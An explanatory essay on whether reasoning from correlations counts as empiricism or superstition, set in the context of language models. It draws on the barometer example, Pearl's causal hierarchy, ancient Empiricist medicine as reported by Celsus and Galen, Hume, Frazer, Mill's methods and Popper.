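# Is reasoning by correlation empiricism or superstition? The dispute and what it means for language models

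## What is in dispute, and what do the terms mean?

Reasoning by correlation means predicting one thing from another because the two have gone together before, whether or not anyone knows why. Physicians in ancient Greece argued over its value. Some people think all learning from experience is reasoning by correlation, while others think scientists had to move beyond it and look for causes. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have revived the dispute because their developers train them on statistical regularities in text.

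A barometer illustrates the dispute. When the needle falls, a storm often follows, so the reading is useful to anyone planning to sail. But pushing the needle down with a finger does not bring a storm, because low air pressure causes both the needle's fall and the bad weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) takes the example from a 1969 paper by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and uses it against theories that define a cause as something that is regularly followed by its effect.

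### The barometer and the basic terms

Some invented figures for 1,000 days make the terms exact.

| Air pressure | Days with needle low | Storms on those days | Days with needle high | Storms on those days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (200 days) | 190 | 114 | 10 | 6 |
| Normal (800 days) | 40 | 2 | 760 | 38 |
| All days | 230 | 116 | 770 | 44 |

A *correlation* is any statistical association, meaning that knowing one thing improves the prediction of another. Storms come on 50% of the days when the needle is low and on 6% of the others. Formally, two events correlate when the probability of both together differs from the product of their separate probabilities. Here, a low needle and a storm coincide on 11.6% of days, compared with the 3.7% expected if they were independent. The term is broader than the correlation coefficient in statistics textbooks. *Why Correlation Usually ≠ Causation*,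 an essay on why observed associations so often mislead, extends it to the predictions of an opaque neural network. Correlation also has no direction. If a low needle makes a storm more likely, then a storm makes it more likely that the needle was low.

A *confounder* is a common cause of two things that makes them go together although neither causes the other. Air pressure is the confounder here, and the table shows how to detect it. On low-pressure days the chance of a storm is 60% whether the needle is low or high, and on normal days it is 5% either way. Once we know the pressure, the needle doesn't help us predict a storm. In the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's term, the pressure "screens off" the needle from the storm.

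A *cause* is something that, if changed while the background stayed fixed, would change the effect or its probability. The definition includes probability because most causes do not always produce their effects; many smokers never get lung cancer. It holds the background fixed because other causes can hide the effect. In a hypothetical example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, country people smoke far more than city people, but city air causes lung cancer even more strongly than smoking does. Smokers as a whole might then get less lung cancer than non-smokers, although smoking raises the risk in both places.

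To *intervene* on a variable is to set it from outside rather than observe its value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists the conditions under which pushing the needle counts as an intervention. The push must completely override whatever moved the needle before. It must not depend on anything else that affects the weather. If someone pushes the needle down only when the air pressure is low, storms will follow the pushing even though it doesn't cause them. Any effect the push has on the weather must also come through the needle's position. Giving patients a drug breaks this last condition if they recover because a doctor gave them a pill, not because of the drug in it. If someone pushes the needle down every morning regardless of the weather, storms will still come on 160 days in 1,000.

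A *mechanism* consists of the parts and steps by which a cause brings about its effect. Philosophers have proposed many stricter definitions, but most now agree on the minimal one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015): parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for the phenomenon. In a dial barometer, falling pressure lets a sealed metal capsule expand, and levers turn the needle. Rain forms when moist air rises and cools, and its vapour condenses. Papineau (1978) distinguishes a step in a mechanism from a mere accompaniment. The rain would not have come without the condensation, but it would have come even if the barometer had not fallen.

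### Two questions that people run together

"Correlation is not causation" can express two separate worries. The first is whether we are justified in inferring causes from observation alone, without intervening. The second is whether we are justified in accepting a causal claim without knowing how the cause works.

The table already gives a partial answer on observation, because it can be used to calculate what pushing the needle down would do. The storm rate for a low needle at each level of pressure, weighted by how common that pressure is, gives 60% × 0.2 + 5% × 0.8 = 16%. This is the right answer, obtained without anyone touching the needle. The computer scientist Pearl (2018) gives the general formula and the assumption it requires in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*. The calculation is correct only if pressure is the sole common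 cause of needle and storm. In this set-up, no amount of data on the three variables can test that assumption, so it has to come from another source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point with two sets of equations that imply the same correlations among three variables but have different implications for whether changing one would change another.

The evidence suggests that the assumption often fails in practice. *Why Correlation Usually ≠ Causation* cites a 1987 study by Fraker and Maynard, which compared estimates from observational data on government jobs programmes with the results of randomised experiments. For one programme, none of the 12 estimates came reasonably close to the experimental result; for another, 4 of 12 did. The essay conjectures that confounding becomes the normal case as systems grow, because two variables have few ways of being directly connected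 as cause and effect but very many ways of sharing a distant cause. In a comment printed with the essay, the causal-inference researcher Ilya Shpitser agrees that the indirect routes far outnumber the direct ones.

A *randomised trial* assigns treatment by chance, so that the groups differ systematically only in the treatment. This removes most of the worry about observation. In a barometer trial, an experimenter would toss a coin each morning and push the needle down on heads and up on tails. Low-pressure days would then fall about equally into both groups, as would every other influence on the weather, including those nobody has thought of. Any lasting difference in storms would have to come from the pushing. The groups are balanced only on average, so they can still differ by chance in a short trial.

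A trial does not resolve the worry about mechanism. *The failure of drug repurposing for COVID-19*, a paper that wants trials and laboratory evidence used together, grants that a randomised trial can work as a "black-box tool", supporting a causal conclusion when nobody knows how the treatment acts. *Causality, mediation and time* reports the view that most scientists would hesitate to recommend a treatment if the only evidence for it were a better result in a trial, with no idea why. In practice, according to *Causal Pluralism in Medicine and its Implications for Clinical Practice*, researchers usually have laboratory reasons to expect a drug to work before they pay for a trial. Trials of side effects usually lack evidence of mechanism, but medicine accepts their results anyway because safety is at stake.

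We can also know a mechanism without having intervened. Nobody has moved the moon to see what happens to the tides, but nobody doubts that its gravity causes them. So a person can require intervention without requiring a known mechanism, or the other way round, and an argument for one requirement is not an argument for the other.

"Knowing the mechanism" can mean knowing how a cause produces its effect, or knowing only that some mechanism links them. Williamson (2019), in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, argues that a causal claim in medicine normally requires both a correlation and an underlying mechanism that can account for it. *What do we need to establish about a mechanism?* (2015) explains that it is often enough to establish that such a mechanism exists, without specifying its details.

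### Pearl's three kinds of question

Pearl sorts questions by the information needed to answer them, and the barometer supplies one of each kind.

- **Seeing** asks what goes with what. The needle has fallen: how likely is a storm? In symbols this is P(storm | needle low), and the table gives 50%.
- **Doing** asks what happens if I act. If I push the needle down, how likely is a storm? Pearl writes P(storm | do(needle low)), where "do" marks an intervention, and the answer is 16%.
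- **Imagining** asks what would have happened otherwise. The needle fell and a storm came: would it have come if the needle had stayed up? It would, since the needle plays no part in making storms.

Pearl claims that information about seeing is never enough by itself to answer a question about doing, "regardless of how big the data". For example, a shop's sales records do not settle what would happen if it doubled its prices now, because customers may not react as they did to earlier price rises. Experiments are also not enough to answer questions about imagining, because nobody can take the patients who received a drug and run the same weeks again without it. Answering such a question requires a model of how the outcome comes about. Courts face the same problem when they ask whether an injury would have happened but for the defendant's act.

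The claim rules out getting the answer from the data alone. It does not contradict the calculation that gave 16% without an experiment, because that calculation also used an assumption about causes.

Pearl built the scheme partly as a criticism of machine learning, which he placed almost entirely under seeing. He compared machine learning to the natural selection that gave eagles their eyesight over millions of years. People made eyeglasses and telescopes in barely a thousand years, which he credited to their ability to imagine changes before making them. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) still uses the classification, putting ordinary learning from data under seeing and "multi-armed bandits" under doing. These bandits are programs that repeatedly choose among options and learn from the payoffs, like a gambler trying a row of slot machines.

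### Superstition and empiricism

As a working definition, a superstition is a belief in a causal connection that the evidence does not support and that its holder does not expose to correction. Dictionaries tend to define superstition by where a belief comes from. Merriam-Webster's *Superstition*, in its version for children, lists ignorance, fear of the unknown and trust in magic. A definition based on evidence works better here because a belief born of ignorance may turn out to be true and well supported.

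Superstition requires both a belief, drawn from a correlation, that one thing causes another and a failure to check that belief. A sailor who reads the barometer and stays in port is not superstitious, because he doesn't believe the needle causes the storm. *Why Correlation Usually ≠ Causation* repeats a story about an old weight-training author who noticed that thin secretaries sat more upright than fat ones, and advised his own secretary to sit upright to lose weight. His advice was a mistake, and it would become a superstition if he kept giving it without ever checking whether anyone who took it lost weight.

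The meaning of "empiricism" has changed more than once, which causes some of the dispute. *From Empirics to Empiricists* (Vanzo, 2014) traces the history. In early modern Europe, an "empiric" was usually a physician without medical learning who prescribed whatever seemed to have worked before, and the word was close to an insult. Francis Bacon, whom later historians called the father of empiricism, described the empirics' philosophy as a "false philosophy" because the empirics gathered experiments but failed to draw true theories from them. Leibniz used the word more mildly. He wrote that we are all empirics in three quarters of our actions. For example, we expect the sun to rise because it always has, and only the astronomer judges this by reason.

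In all these uses, empiricism is a practice. Kant made it a theory of knowledge, the view that all our concepts come from experience and that we can know nothing substantive about the world independently of it. Vanzo stresses in *The Prehistory of Empiricism* that this shifted attention from how to investigate things to where knowledge comes from. The two senses are independent, since a quack may have no theory of knowledge, and a philosopher who traces all knowledge to experience may insist on controlled experiments and despise the quack. Calling reasoning by correlation "empiricism" can therefore be praise or an insult.

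### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further by reward. Developers first collect an enormous amount of text and split it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network is a long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers. It takes text as input and assigns a probability to every token that might come next.

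Before training, a network given the words "the barometer is falling, so expect" spreads its probability more or less evenly over tens of thousands of possible next tokens. The training program looks up the token that came next in the text, say "rain", and computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that token. A probability of one in ten gives a penalty of 2.3, and one in two gives 0.7. The program then shifts all the network's adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, and repeats the process on other text, over trillions of tokens.

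Formally this is seeing, because the network estimates the probability of the next token given the text so far. But people wrote the text, and much of it reports experiments and explains mechanisms, so some researchers think a model can learn causal structure from it.

In the reward stage, the model produces answers and each one receives a score. The score may come from human raters, a second network trained to imitate them, or an automatic check such as whether a program passes its tests. Training then makes the kinds of answers that score well more likely. This is closer to the gambler at the slot machines, because what the model tries affects what comes back. However, the model directly learns about the effect of its output on the score. It does experiment on software when it learns by running and repairing programs, but getting a high score for an essay about barometers involves no experiment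 on the weather.

What a system learns in either stage may fail elsewhere. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a system learned from and the cases it is used on. If someone carries the barometer from the coast to a village at 1,500 metres, the air pressure drops by about a sixth, more than almost any storm would lower it at sea level. The rule "low needle, storm coming" then predicts a storm every day. Pearl argues that correlations alone cannot identify which part of the system has changed, and that coping with such changes requires a causal model. Someone who knows what a barometer measures would correct for the altitude at once, but so would a system that had only looked for correlations, provided its records included mountain villages and their altitudes. Pushing the needle down by hand also produces a shift, because in the records the air had moved it.

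Critics of reasoning by correlation say it is a pre-scientific habit that the search for causes replaced. Others say belief in causes is the pre-scientific habit. Wittgenstein (1922), in *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*, called belief in the causal nexus superstition, and the statistician Karl Pearson treated causation as one kind of correlation.

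## Can medicine rest on what has worked, without hidden causes?

The earliest full argument over reasoning by correlation was among physicians. *Hellenistic medical epistemology* (Hankinson, 1998) places it mainly in Alexandria, in the three centuries after 323 BC. The Empiricists, whose name gave Leibniz his word for people who act from habit, held that a doctor needs only experience of which treatments have worked. Their opponents, whom they called Rationalists or Dogmatists, included Herophilus, Erasistratus and Asclepiades. The Rationalists disagreed with one another about how the body works, but they all thought a doctor had to know how it works to treat it properly.

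The Empiricists' own books are lost, and we know their argument mostly from two later writers. The Roman encyclopaedist Celsus sets out the Empiricist and Rationalist cases in *De Medicina* (first century AD, translated by W. G. Spencer in 1935), then gives his own verdict. Galen, a Greek physician of the second century, wrote *On Medical Experience* before he was twenty. His teacher Pelops, a Rationalist, had debated an Empiricist named Philip for two days, and Galen wrote up both sides as an exercise. The full text survives only in Arabic. Kupreeva reconstructs its argument in *Galen's Empiricist Background*.

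### Why the Empiricists gave up on hidden causes

The Rationalists wanted a doctor to know the hidden causes of disease, how breathing and digestion work, and the internal organs. Herophilus blamed disease on the body's fluids, Erasistratus on blood that had leaked into vessels meant for air, and Asclepiades on particles stuck in invisible pores. The Rationalists thought the right treatment depended on which theory was true. Celsus gives digestion as an example. If the stomach grinds food up, the patient should eat what grinds easily. If food rots in the belly, he should eat what rots quickly, and if heat cooks it, he should eat what produces heat.

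The Empiricists pointed out that doctors with rival theories of digestion agreed on which foods were easy to digest. The doctors could not have learned this from their conflicting theories, so they must have learned it from experience. In Celsus's summary of the Empiricist view, "it does not matter what produces the disease but what relieves it". Defenders of evidence-based medicine argue similarly today about treatments that have passed trials but that nobody can explain.

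The argument shows that a doctor can choose a diet without settling how digestion works. But the Empiricists also concluded from the disagreement about digestion that nobody can understand nature at all, which does not follow. Galen's Empiricist could list six theories of digestion because doctors then had no way to decide among them, but later physiologists found a way to do so.

### How an Empiricist learned

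An Empiricist drew on his own observations, the recorded observations of others, and the move from a known case to a similar one.

An Empiricist doctor's own observation started with a single trial, made by chance, on purpose, or in imitation of something that had worked before. He noted the visible symptoms, the treatment and the result. He identified a disease by a group of symptoms that appeared, grew and faded together, without asking what caused them. One such group was phrenitis, a feverish delirium in which patients raved and plucked at their bedclothes. Empiricists treated it by pouring liquid over the patient's head, and let blood only if the patient also seemed to have too much of it.

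No single doctor sees enough cases, so the Empiricists also relied on written records. Galen's Empiricist cites the *Epidemics*, a Hippocratic collection of case notes, as a record of what its author observed and remembered. When a doctor met a disease that he had never seen and the records didn't cover, he tried what had worked for the most similar disease.

Repeated trials added up to a "theorem", which stated whether a result followed always, for the most part, about half the time, or rarely. In a passage that Kupreeva quotes from another of Galen's works, the Empiricists count something as a theorem only if the doctor also knows the results to the contrary. A doctor who knew of many cures by a drug, but did not know how often it had failed, did not yet have medical knowledge of it.

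The Empiricists did allow some reasoning. They accepted inference to things that are hidden at the moment but could be observed, and called it *epilogism*. For example, a doctor who suspects an abscess in the bladder can check with a lancet. They rejected *analogism*, which Galen describes as starting from what is apparent and ending in what is "entirely unclear" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient and Medieval Empiricism*, 2017). The theory that inflammation comes from atoms blocking the pores relied on analogism, because no doctor could ever observe an atom stuck in a pore.

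Which questions can be tested depends on what people are able and willing to examine. Galen's Empiricist also held that no test could settle whether phrenitis begins in the brain or in the membranes around it. Later pathologists could examine both after a patient's death. Some Empiricists thought examining the dead was pointless because, they said, death alters the organs.

### Which circumstances matter?

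Any cure takes place amid countless circumstances, such as the season, the patient's last meal and the order in which the symptoms came. Some of these matter a great deal. For example, ancient doctors thought lethargy after convulsions was a bad sign, but they did not take convulsions after lethargy as a sign of death. The Rationalists argued that a doctor cannot record everything, and that without a theory he cannot know what to leave out or which of the things that came before a recovery caused it.

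Galen's Empiricist replies that Socrates is the same man in the army and in the city, before and after a bath, and that phrenitis likewise stays the same disease when circumstances change. If a man had it because it was winter, he would not have it in summer, and if he had it because his stomach was full, he would not have it on an empty one. So a doctor who sees enough varied cases can discard the irrelevant circumstances without theory.

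This answer works well for circumstances that vary independently, but many do not. According to Celsus, the Empiricists traced medicine back to sick people who had no doctors. Some ate in the first days of their illness, others lost their appetite and fasted, and those who fasted did better. But those who lost their appetite may have had a different illness that was easier to recover from. Fasting would then have made no difference, and watching a thousand more such patients would not have revealed this, because nobody was deciding who ate and who fasted.

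About nine centuries after Celsus, the Persian physician al-Razi compared treated and untreated patients. Howick, in a 2016 commentary for the James Lind Library, quotes al-Razi's report that he bled one group of patients who had what he took for warning signs of meningitis and deliberately left another group unbled. Everyone in the unbled group developed the disease. Since bloodletting does not prevent meningitis, the groups probably differed in some other way, and the report does not indicate how al-Razi chose them.

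The Rationalists were no better at picking out what mattered. The theory that blocked pores caused disease gave a doctor only a few things to attend to, but they were the wrong ones.

### How many observations are enough?

The Rationalist in Galen's dialogue saves his main argument for last. It is a version of the heap puzzle, or *sorites*, which asks how adding single grains can ever produce a heap:

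1. Seeing a remedy work once does not give a doctor medical knowledge. The Empiricists agreed.
2. If some number of observations falls short of knowledge, one more observation of the same kind will not make up the difference.
3. So no number of observations ever gives medical knowledge.

He also puts it as a plain question: how many times is "very many times"?

The Empiricist replies that experience includes failures as well as successes. Suppose a drug helps 200 people and harms 20. A doctor's first six patients might include three of each, and he couldn't know that this was unusual. He has to observe many more patients until he knows the proportion.

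Modern arithmetic supports the advice. If the six patients are chosen at random from the 220, the chance of an even split is only about one in 100. A doctor who stopped at six would be more likely to make the opposite mistake and conclude that the drug always works, because the chance that it helps all six is 56%. With 60 patients, the chance of seeing no failure falls to about one in 800.

This reply only partly resolves the puzzle. Kupreeva thinks it succeeds, because the heap argument assumes identical observations and the Empiricist is measuring a proportion. But the Empiricist still tells the doctor to wait for "very many people", and his four grades also have blurred edges, since no single failure turns "for the most part" into "half the time". A better answer is that confidence comes in degrees. No one patient turns ignorance into knowledge, but 60 patients are much better evidence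 than six, and the heap argument does not show otherwise.

The Rationalists also needed enough observations, because their theories started from observed facts. Some of them held that heat digests food in the same way that it cooks it, and offered as proof that rockfish both cooks faster and digests more easily than beef. But a doctor whose first patient happened to digest beef more easily might assume that this was true of everyone, and then look for the cause of something untrue.

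### What can experience say about a new disease?

The Rationalists argued that doctors must study hidden causes because nobody has experience of a new disease. The Empiricists answered that there were no new diseases left to find, and that if one did appear, a doctor should try the remedies for the disease it most resembled.

Celsus thought the claim about new diseases plainly false. In his own time a woman died within hours after flesh prolapsed from her genitals and turned gangrenous, and the most eminent doctors could neither identify the disease nor find a remedy. He suspected that none of them dared to try anything for fear of seeming to have killed a distinguished patient.

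He also thought that relying on resemblance takes reasoning. Any two illnesses are alike in some ways and different in others, so the doctor has to judge which similarities matter for treatment. Past cases can help if they show, for instance, that patients with a certain kind of swelling tend to respond to the same drug. They are little help if the new disease equally resembles two old ones that need opposite treatments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Galen similarly objected that doctors who refuse to look for underlying causes have no systematic way of choosing a therapy for cases unlike any they have seen.

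### The Methodists, Celsus and Galen

The Methodists, who claimed the authority of the physician Themison, rejected both sides. They held that no cause of any kind affects how a disease should be treated, and sorted diseases into constriction, flux and a mixture of the two. The doctor relaxed a constricted body and restrained a flux, allowing for whether the illness was acute or chronic, growing or fading. Celsus thought they had taken something away from the Empiricists' method and added nothing. He wrote that their approach suited people who treat cattle or run large hospitals, because such people cannot attend to the particulars of each case. Vomiting blood and vomiting bile, for example, are both fluxes but need different treatment.

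Celsus called his own position intermediate. He wanted doctors to reason from evident causes and leave hidden ones to their private study. He admired a doctor named Cassius, whose patient had a fever and great thirst. Cassius learned that the trouble had begun after the man got drunk, so he gave him cold water to weaken the wine, and the fever passed as the man slept and sweated. The James Lind Library commentary classes Celsus as an Empiricist. That label fits his views on treating patients better than his views on training doctors, since he believed that studying nature makes a better doctor and that learners must dissect the dead.

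Celsus also explained why evident causes act irregularly. Erasistratus had denied that cold, fatigue and the like cause disease, because many people suffer them and stay well. Celsus replied that a cause may need to combine with something else, such as a weakness already in the patient, before it does harm. Erasistratus's own theory had the same difficulty, since two people can be equally over-full of blood and yet only one falls ill.

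Galen went further towards the Rationalists while keeping much of what he had learned from the Empiricists. He used their four grades of frequency in diagnosis and praised their consistency. He mocked "part-time" Rationalists who looked for the cause of an inflamed stomach but relied on experience to treat weak digestion. He wrote that some remedies come from reason alone, some from trial alone, and some need both. He used the term "differentiated experience" for a method in which the doctor works out by reason the conditions under which a substance shows its powers, then tests it under those conditions. A single trial could be enough if done properly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this very close to the theory, if not the practice, of the controlled experiment.

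A single trial is only as good as the reasoning behind it, and Galen reasoned from a mistaken physiology of blended qualities. Doctors kept bleeding and purging patients until modern times because they accepted the related theory of four humours. Those patients would have fared better if their doctors had shared the Empiricists' distrust of such theories, provided that someone had also fairly compared patients who were bled with patients who were not.

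### One patient, treated by each school

The disagreement affected how doctors treated patients. Galen's dialogue describes an illness called loss of memory, in which the patient sinks into sleep. The Rationalist reasons that the disease is an inflammation of the membrane around the brain and that motion harms any inflamed organ, so he forbids anyone to speak to the patient. The Empiricist has often sat with such patients and seen them get worse whenever nobody roused them, so he orders the household to keep the man awake.

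Judging by Celsus's account, a Methodist would ask only whether the patient's body was constricted or in flux, and would relax or tighten it accordingly. Celsus himself would ask whether the illness had followed cold, drink or exhaustion. Galen would ask which patients benefit from being roused, and would use his physiology to answer.

The Empiricist has the best evidence because he has seen what happens to patients left asleep. That evidence is still not conclusive, because the patients nobody managed to rouse may have been the ones already dying.

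### What the Empiricists required of a belief

Suppose a man wears a charm and recovers from a fever. A superstitious person concludes that the charm cured him without checking other cases. An Empiricist could not dismiss the charm for lack of a mechanism, since he didn't ask for mechanisms. But before recommending it, he would have to find out what happened to other people who wore it, including those who died, and say how often recovery followed. If later wearers recovered less often, he could lower the charm's grade. He also could not defend the charm by appealing to a power that nobody could ever observe, because that would be analogism.

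These rules allow a belief to be corrected, but a useless remedy can still satisfy them. If 200 of 220 wearers recover, the charm looks like a remedy that works for the most part, even if the same proportion of people recover without it. The Empiricists sometimes made the necessary comparison, as they did between patients who ate and those who fasted, but their definition of a theorem did not require it.

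## If learning from experience is habit, what separates science from superstition?

Leibniz compared people with animals when he wrote that they are mere "empirics" in most of what they do. His example in *The Monadology* (1714) is a dog that howls and runs away at the sight of a stick, because it remembers the pain that came with the stick before and expects it again. One hard beating may be enough, because a single strong impression can have the same effect as a long habit.

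In *New Essays on Human Understanding*, written around 1704, Leibniz explains what the dog lacks. Animals, and people who act from habit, expect a new situation to turn out like similar old ones, but they don't know "whether the same reasons are at work". He thought this was why animals are so easy to trap. People can make the same mistake. The Greeks and Romans always saw both day and night within 24 hours, but anyone who assumed this happens everywhere on earth would be wrong near the North Pole. Someone who knows why night follows day also knows where to expect exceptions, so the wisest people look for the reason behind a regularity when they can.

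This is good advice, but it leaves open how anyone finds the reason. Leibniz held that we can prove truths of arithmetic and geometry that no number of instances could establish. The earth's rotation can't be proved that way, so astronomers had to infer it from observations, and they forecast tomorrow's sunrise by assuming that the earth will keep turning as it has so far. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that all reasoning about causes depends on such an assumption and that nobody can justify it.

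### Hume's argument

Hume made the argument in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). It goes roughly as follows:

1. Nobody observes a cause forcing its effect to happen. When one billiard ball hits another, we see the first ball arrive and then the second ball move. In *Of the idea of necessary connexion*, Hume challenges anyone who disagrees to produce a single case in which we can see the power itself.
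2. Repetition changes only the observer. Today's collision has no influence on last year's, so a thousand collisions show us no more power than one did. But after enough of them, we see the first ball coming and expect the second to move. Hume thought our idea of necessity came from feeling this expectation.
3. The expectation assumes that cases we have not observed resemble those we have. Logic cannot prove this, Hume argues in *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, because we can imagine nature changing its course without contradicting ourselves.
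4. Experience cannot prove it either. If we argue that the future will resemble the past because it always has, we rely on the very assumption we are trying to prove.

Hume argues that even if a hidden power in fire guarantees heat, past experience can't guarantee that the next fire has that power. Experience shows, at most, that the fires we felt had it when we felt them. We recognise the next fire by its look, and a fire could look the same without having the same power.

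Hume concluded that custom, not reason, leads us to infer effects from causes. But custom also leads a man who recovered from a fever while wearing a charm to expect the charm to cure his next one. Lyons (2001), in *General Rules and the Justification of Probable Belief in Hume's Treatise*, points out that Hume nevertheless recommended philosophy over every kind of superstition. Hume therefore needed some way to tell good customs from bad ones.

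### Correcting habits with wider habits

Causes usually come mixed with circumstances that only accompany them. Hume argues in *Of Unphilosophical Probability* that if those circumstances are striking and common enough, they lead us to expect the effect even when the real cause is missing. A man hanging from a high tower in an iron cage trembles, although he knows the iron will hold him, because he associates heights with falling. Prejudice works similarly. Someone who has decided that Irishmen have no wit will still think so while enjoying an Irishman's conversation.

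To correct such mistakes, Hume offered eight *Rules by which to judge of causes and effects*. According to the first three, a cause must be next to its effect in space and time, come before it, and always occur with it. The fourth is that the same cause always produces the same effect, and that the effect never has any other cause. Hume thought we learn this rule from experience in general, and that it lets us draw a conclusion from a single clear experiment.

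The other rules are for comparing cases. If different objects have the same effect, we should look for what they have in common. If similar objects have different effects, we should look for how they differ. If an effect grows and shrinks with its cause, each part of the cause produces part of the effect. Hume warns against concluding this from a few trials, since more heat is pleasant only up to a point. And if an object exists for a while without producing the effect, it needs something else to produce it, much as Celsus said of cold and fatigue.

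Hume's rules deal with the charm better than the Greek Empiricists' did. He says that if an effect can occur without some circumstance, that circumstance is not part of the cause, however often the two have gone together. A doctor who follows this rule has to ask whether feverish patients who wore no charm also recovered. But his rule is too strict. People who have never smoked get lung cancer, but smoking still causes it. The mistake comes from Hume's fourth rule, which allows each effect only one cause. A better test is to compare how often patients recover with and without the charm.

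### Does Hume's answer work?

Hume admitted that there was something odd about his answer, since custom produces both our rash generalisations and the rules that correct them. He thought sceptics would enjoy this "signal contradiction".

On Lyons's reading, good and bad rules have the same origin but differ in their record. A good rule is "extensive", meaning it rests on many experiences, and "constant", meaning it has few or no apparent exceptions. The belief about Irishmen rests on too few experiences, while the rule that like causes have like effects rests on an enormous number. When two rules conflict, we should trust the one with the better record. If two possible causes have always occurred together, their records are equally good, and Lyons thinks we should stay neutral. A controlled experiment can then separate them by producing one without the other.

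None of this answers Hume's sceptical argument, because even the most general rule assumes that the future will resemble the past. The man with the charm and his doctor both make that assumption, and neither could rely on past experience if nature changed its course. As long as it doesn't, the doctor, who has compared more cases, can expect to make fewer mistakes.

Hickerson (2013), in *What the Wise Ought Believe*, asks how Hume can tell us what we ought to believe when he also thinks belief is largely involuntary. The man in the cage, for example, cannot reason himself out of trembling. Hickerson answers that we can reflect on our beliefs, and that this reflection is partly under our control. That seems to be enough for Hume's purpose. A patient who can't stop expecting the charm to work can still find out what happened to patients without one.

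The most serious problem is that a superstition can have an extensive and constant record too. The anthropologist James Frazer described many such practices in *The Golden Bough*, first published in 1890.

### Frazer on magic

In the chapter *Sympathetic Magic*, Frazer says that magic relies on two principles: like produces like, and things that have once touched continue to affect each other. The University of Würzburg's *Theory of Magic* (2019) gives burning an effigy as an example that combines them. The figure looks like the victim and may also contain the victim's hair or nail clippings. Frazer thought each principle misused the association of ideas. Magicians treat things that resemble each other as the same, and things that were once in contact as always in contact.

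In *Magic and Religion* he writes that the principles of association are "excellent in themselves" and that nobody could think without them. They produce science when applied correctly and magic when applied wrongly. He also thought that magicians share the scientist's belief that the same causes always have the same effects, so that belief does not distinguish science from magic.

Frazer's own distinction between magic and science is not much use to someone deciding what to believe, because we can apply it only after we have found out which beliefs are true. He says it is almost a tautology that all magic is false, because if a charm turned out to work we would call it science.

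He has a better explanation of why people go on believing in magic. If they perform a rite every morning to help the sun rise, it seems to succeed every time. They may have thousands of successes and no failures, a record that is both extensive and constant. To test the rite, they would have to skip it one morning, and the more they fear what would happen, the less likely they are to try.

Eighteenth-century physicians criticised quacks, or "empirics", for a similar failure. Vanzo quotes John Gregory, who taught medicine in Edinburgh, as saying that the empirics claimed to rely on experience alone but "have in truth abandoned it". They did not examine each patient's circumstances, so they may have treated many people without learning when a remedy worked.

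### Which dish made the diners ill?

The philosopher John Stuart Mill turned rules like Hume's into a set of methods in *A System of Logic* (1843). He defines the two simplest in the chapter *Of the Four Methods of Experimental Inquiry*. The method of agreement compares different cases in which something happens. The method of difference compares a case in which it happens with an otherwise similar case in which it does not.

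The University of Hong Kong's *Mill's methods* illustrates the method of agreement with a family who fall ill after a buffet. Here are three of the family members, and an invented cousin who stayed well.

| Diner | Oysters | Beef | Salad | Noodles | Ill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Father | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sister | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
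| Cousin | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

To use the method of agreement, we compare the three who fell ill. The father had no beef or salad, and the sister had no noodles, so oysters are the only dish they all ate. To use the method of difference, we compare the mother with the cousin. They ate the same things except for the oysters, and only the mother fell ill.

Both comparisons can mislead. NYU's *Causal Arguments & Mill's Methods* points out that everyone who fell ill might also own an iPhone, so we need background knowledge to decide which circumstances to list. The real cause may also be missing from the table, such as a sauce that people took only with the oysters. The method of agreement also assumes a single cause. Without the cousin for comparison, we couldn't rule out that the noodles poisoned the father and the beef poisoned the sister.

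*Enumerative induction* means generalising from how many times a pattern has repeated, whereas *variational induction* means generalising from what changes and what stays the same when circumstances vary. Mill's methods are variational, although he called them "eliminative", as *Mill's Methods of Induction* notes. The philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch has since applied Mill's methods to language models.

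Suppose 1,000 people eat all four dishes and all fall ill. Illness then follows each dish 1,000 times out of 1,000, and another 1,000 such diners would not help us work out which dish is to blame. We learn more from one cousin who skips the oysters and stays well. People who perform a rite every morning are in the same position as the 1,000 diners. Hume's rules therefore work only if "extensive" refers to the variety of cases as well as their number. He seems to have realised this, because he ends his list by urging us to test whether each circumstance of an experiment was essential.

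The number of cases still matters, because the cousin may just have been lucky. If one person in ten can eat contaminated food without harm, the cousin had a 10% chance of staying well even if the beef was to blame. Three such cousins would all stay well only one time in 1,000. Philosophy Pages describes a stronger comparison, in which four students with indigestion each have a healthy partner who ate the same lunch without the coleslaw. Mill called this the joint method of agreement and difference.

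Mill's methods also depend on enumeration for their assumptions that the illness had a cause and that the same cause would act the same way again. Mill thought that we learn both from simple repetition, and that repetition is reliable here because it covers the whole of human experience. His answer is close to Hume's appeal to the widest rules, and Hume's sceptical argument applies to it too.

### Do we learn by induction at all?

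The philosopher Karl Popper accepted Hume's argument that observations cannot justify a general theory, but he denied that people learn by repetition. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he describes an experiment in which someone held a lit cigarette near the noses of young puppies. The puppies sniffed it once and ran away, and a few days later they ran from a rolled-up piece of white paper. Leibniz had also noticed that one strong experience could be enough. Popper went further and argued that repetition cannot come first, because two events count as a repetition only for someone who already treats them as similar.

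According to Popper, scientists guess at a theory, deduce what it rules out, and look for that. A single black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove. By this test, the man with the charm is superstitious if he has an excuse ready for every patient it fails to cure.

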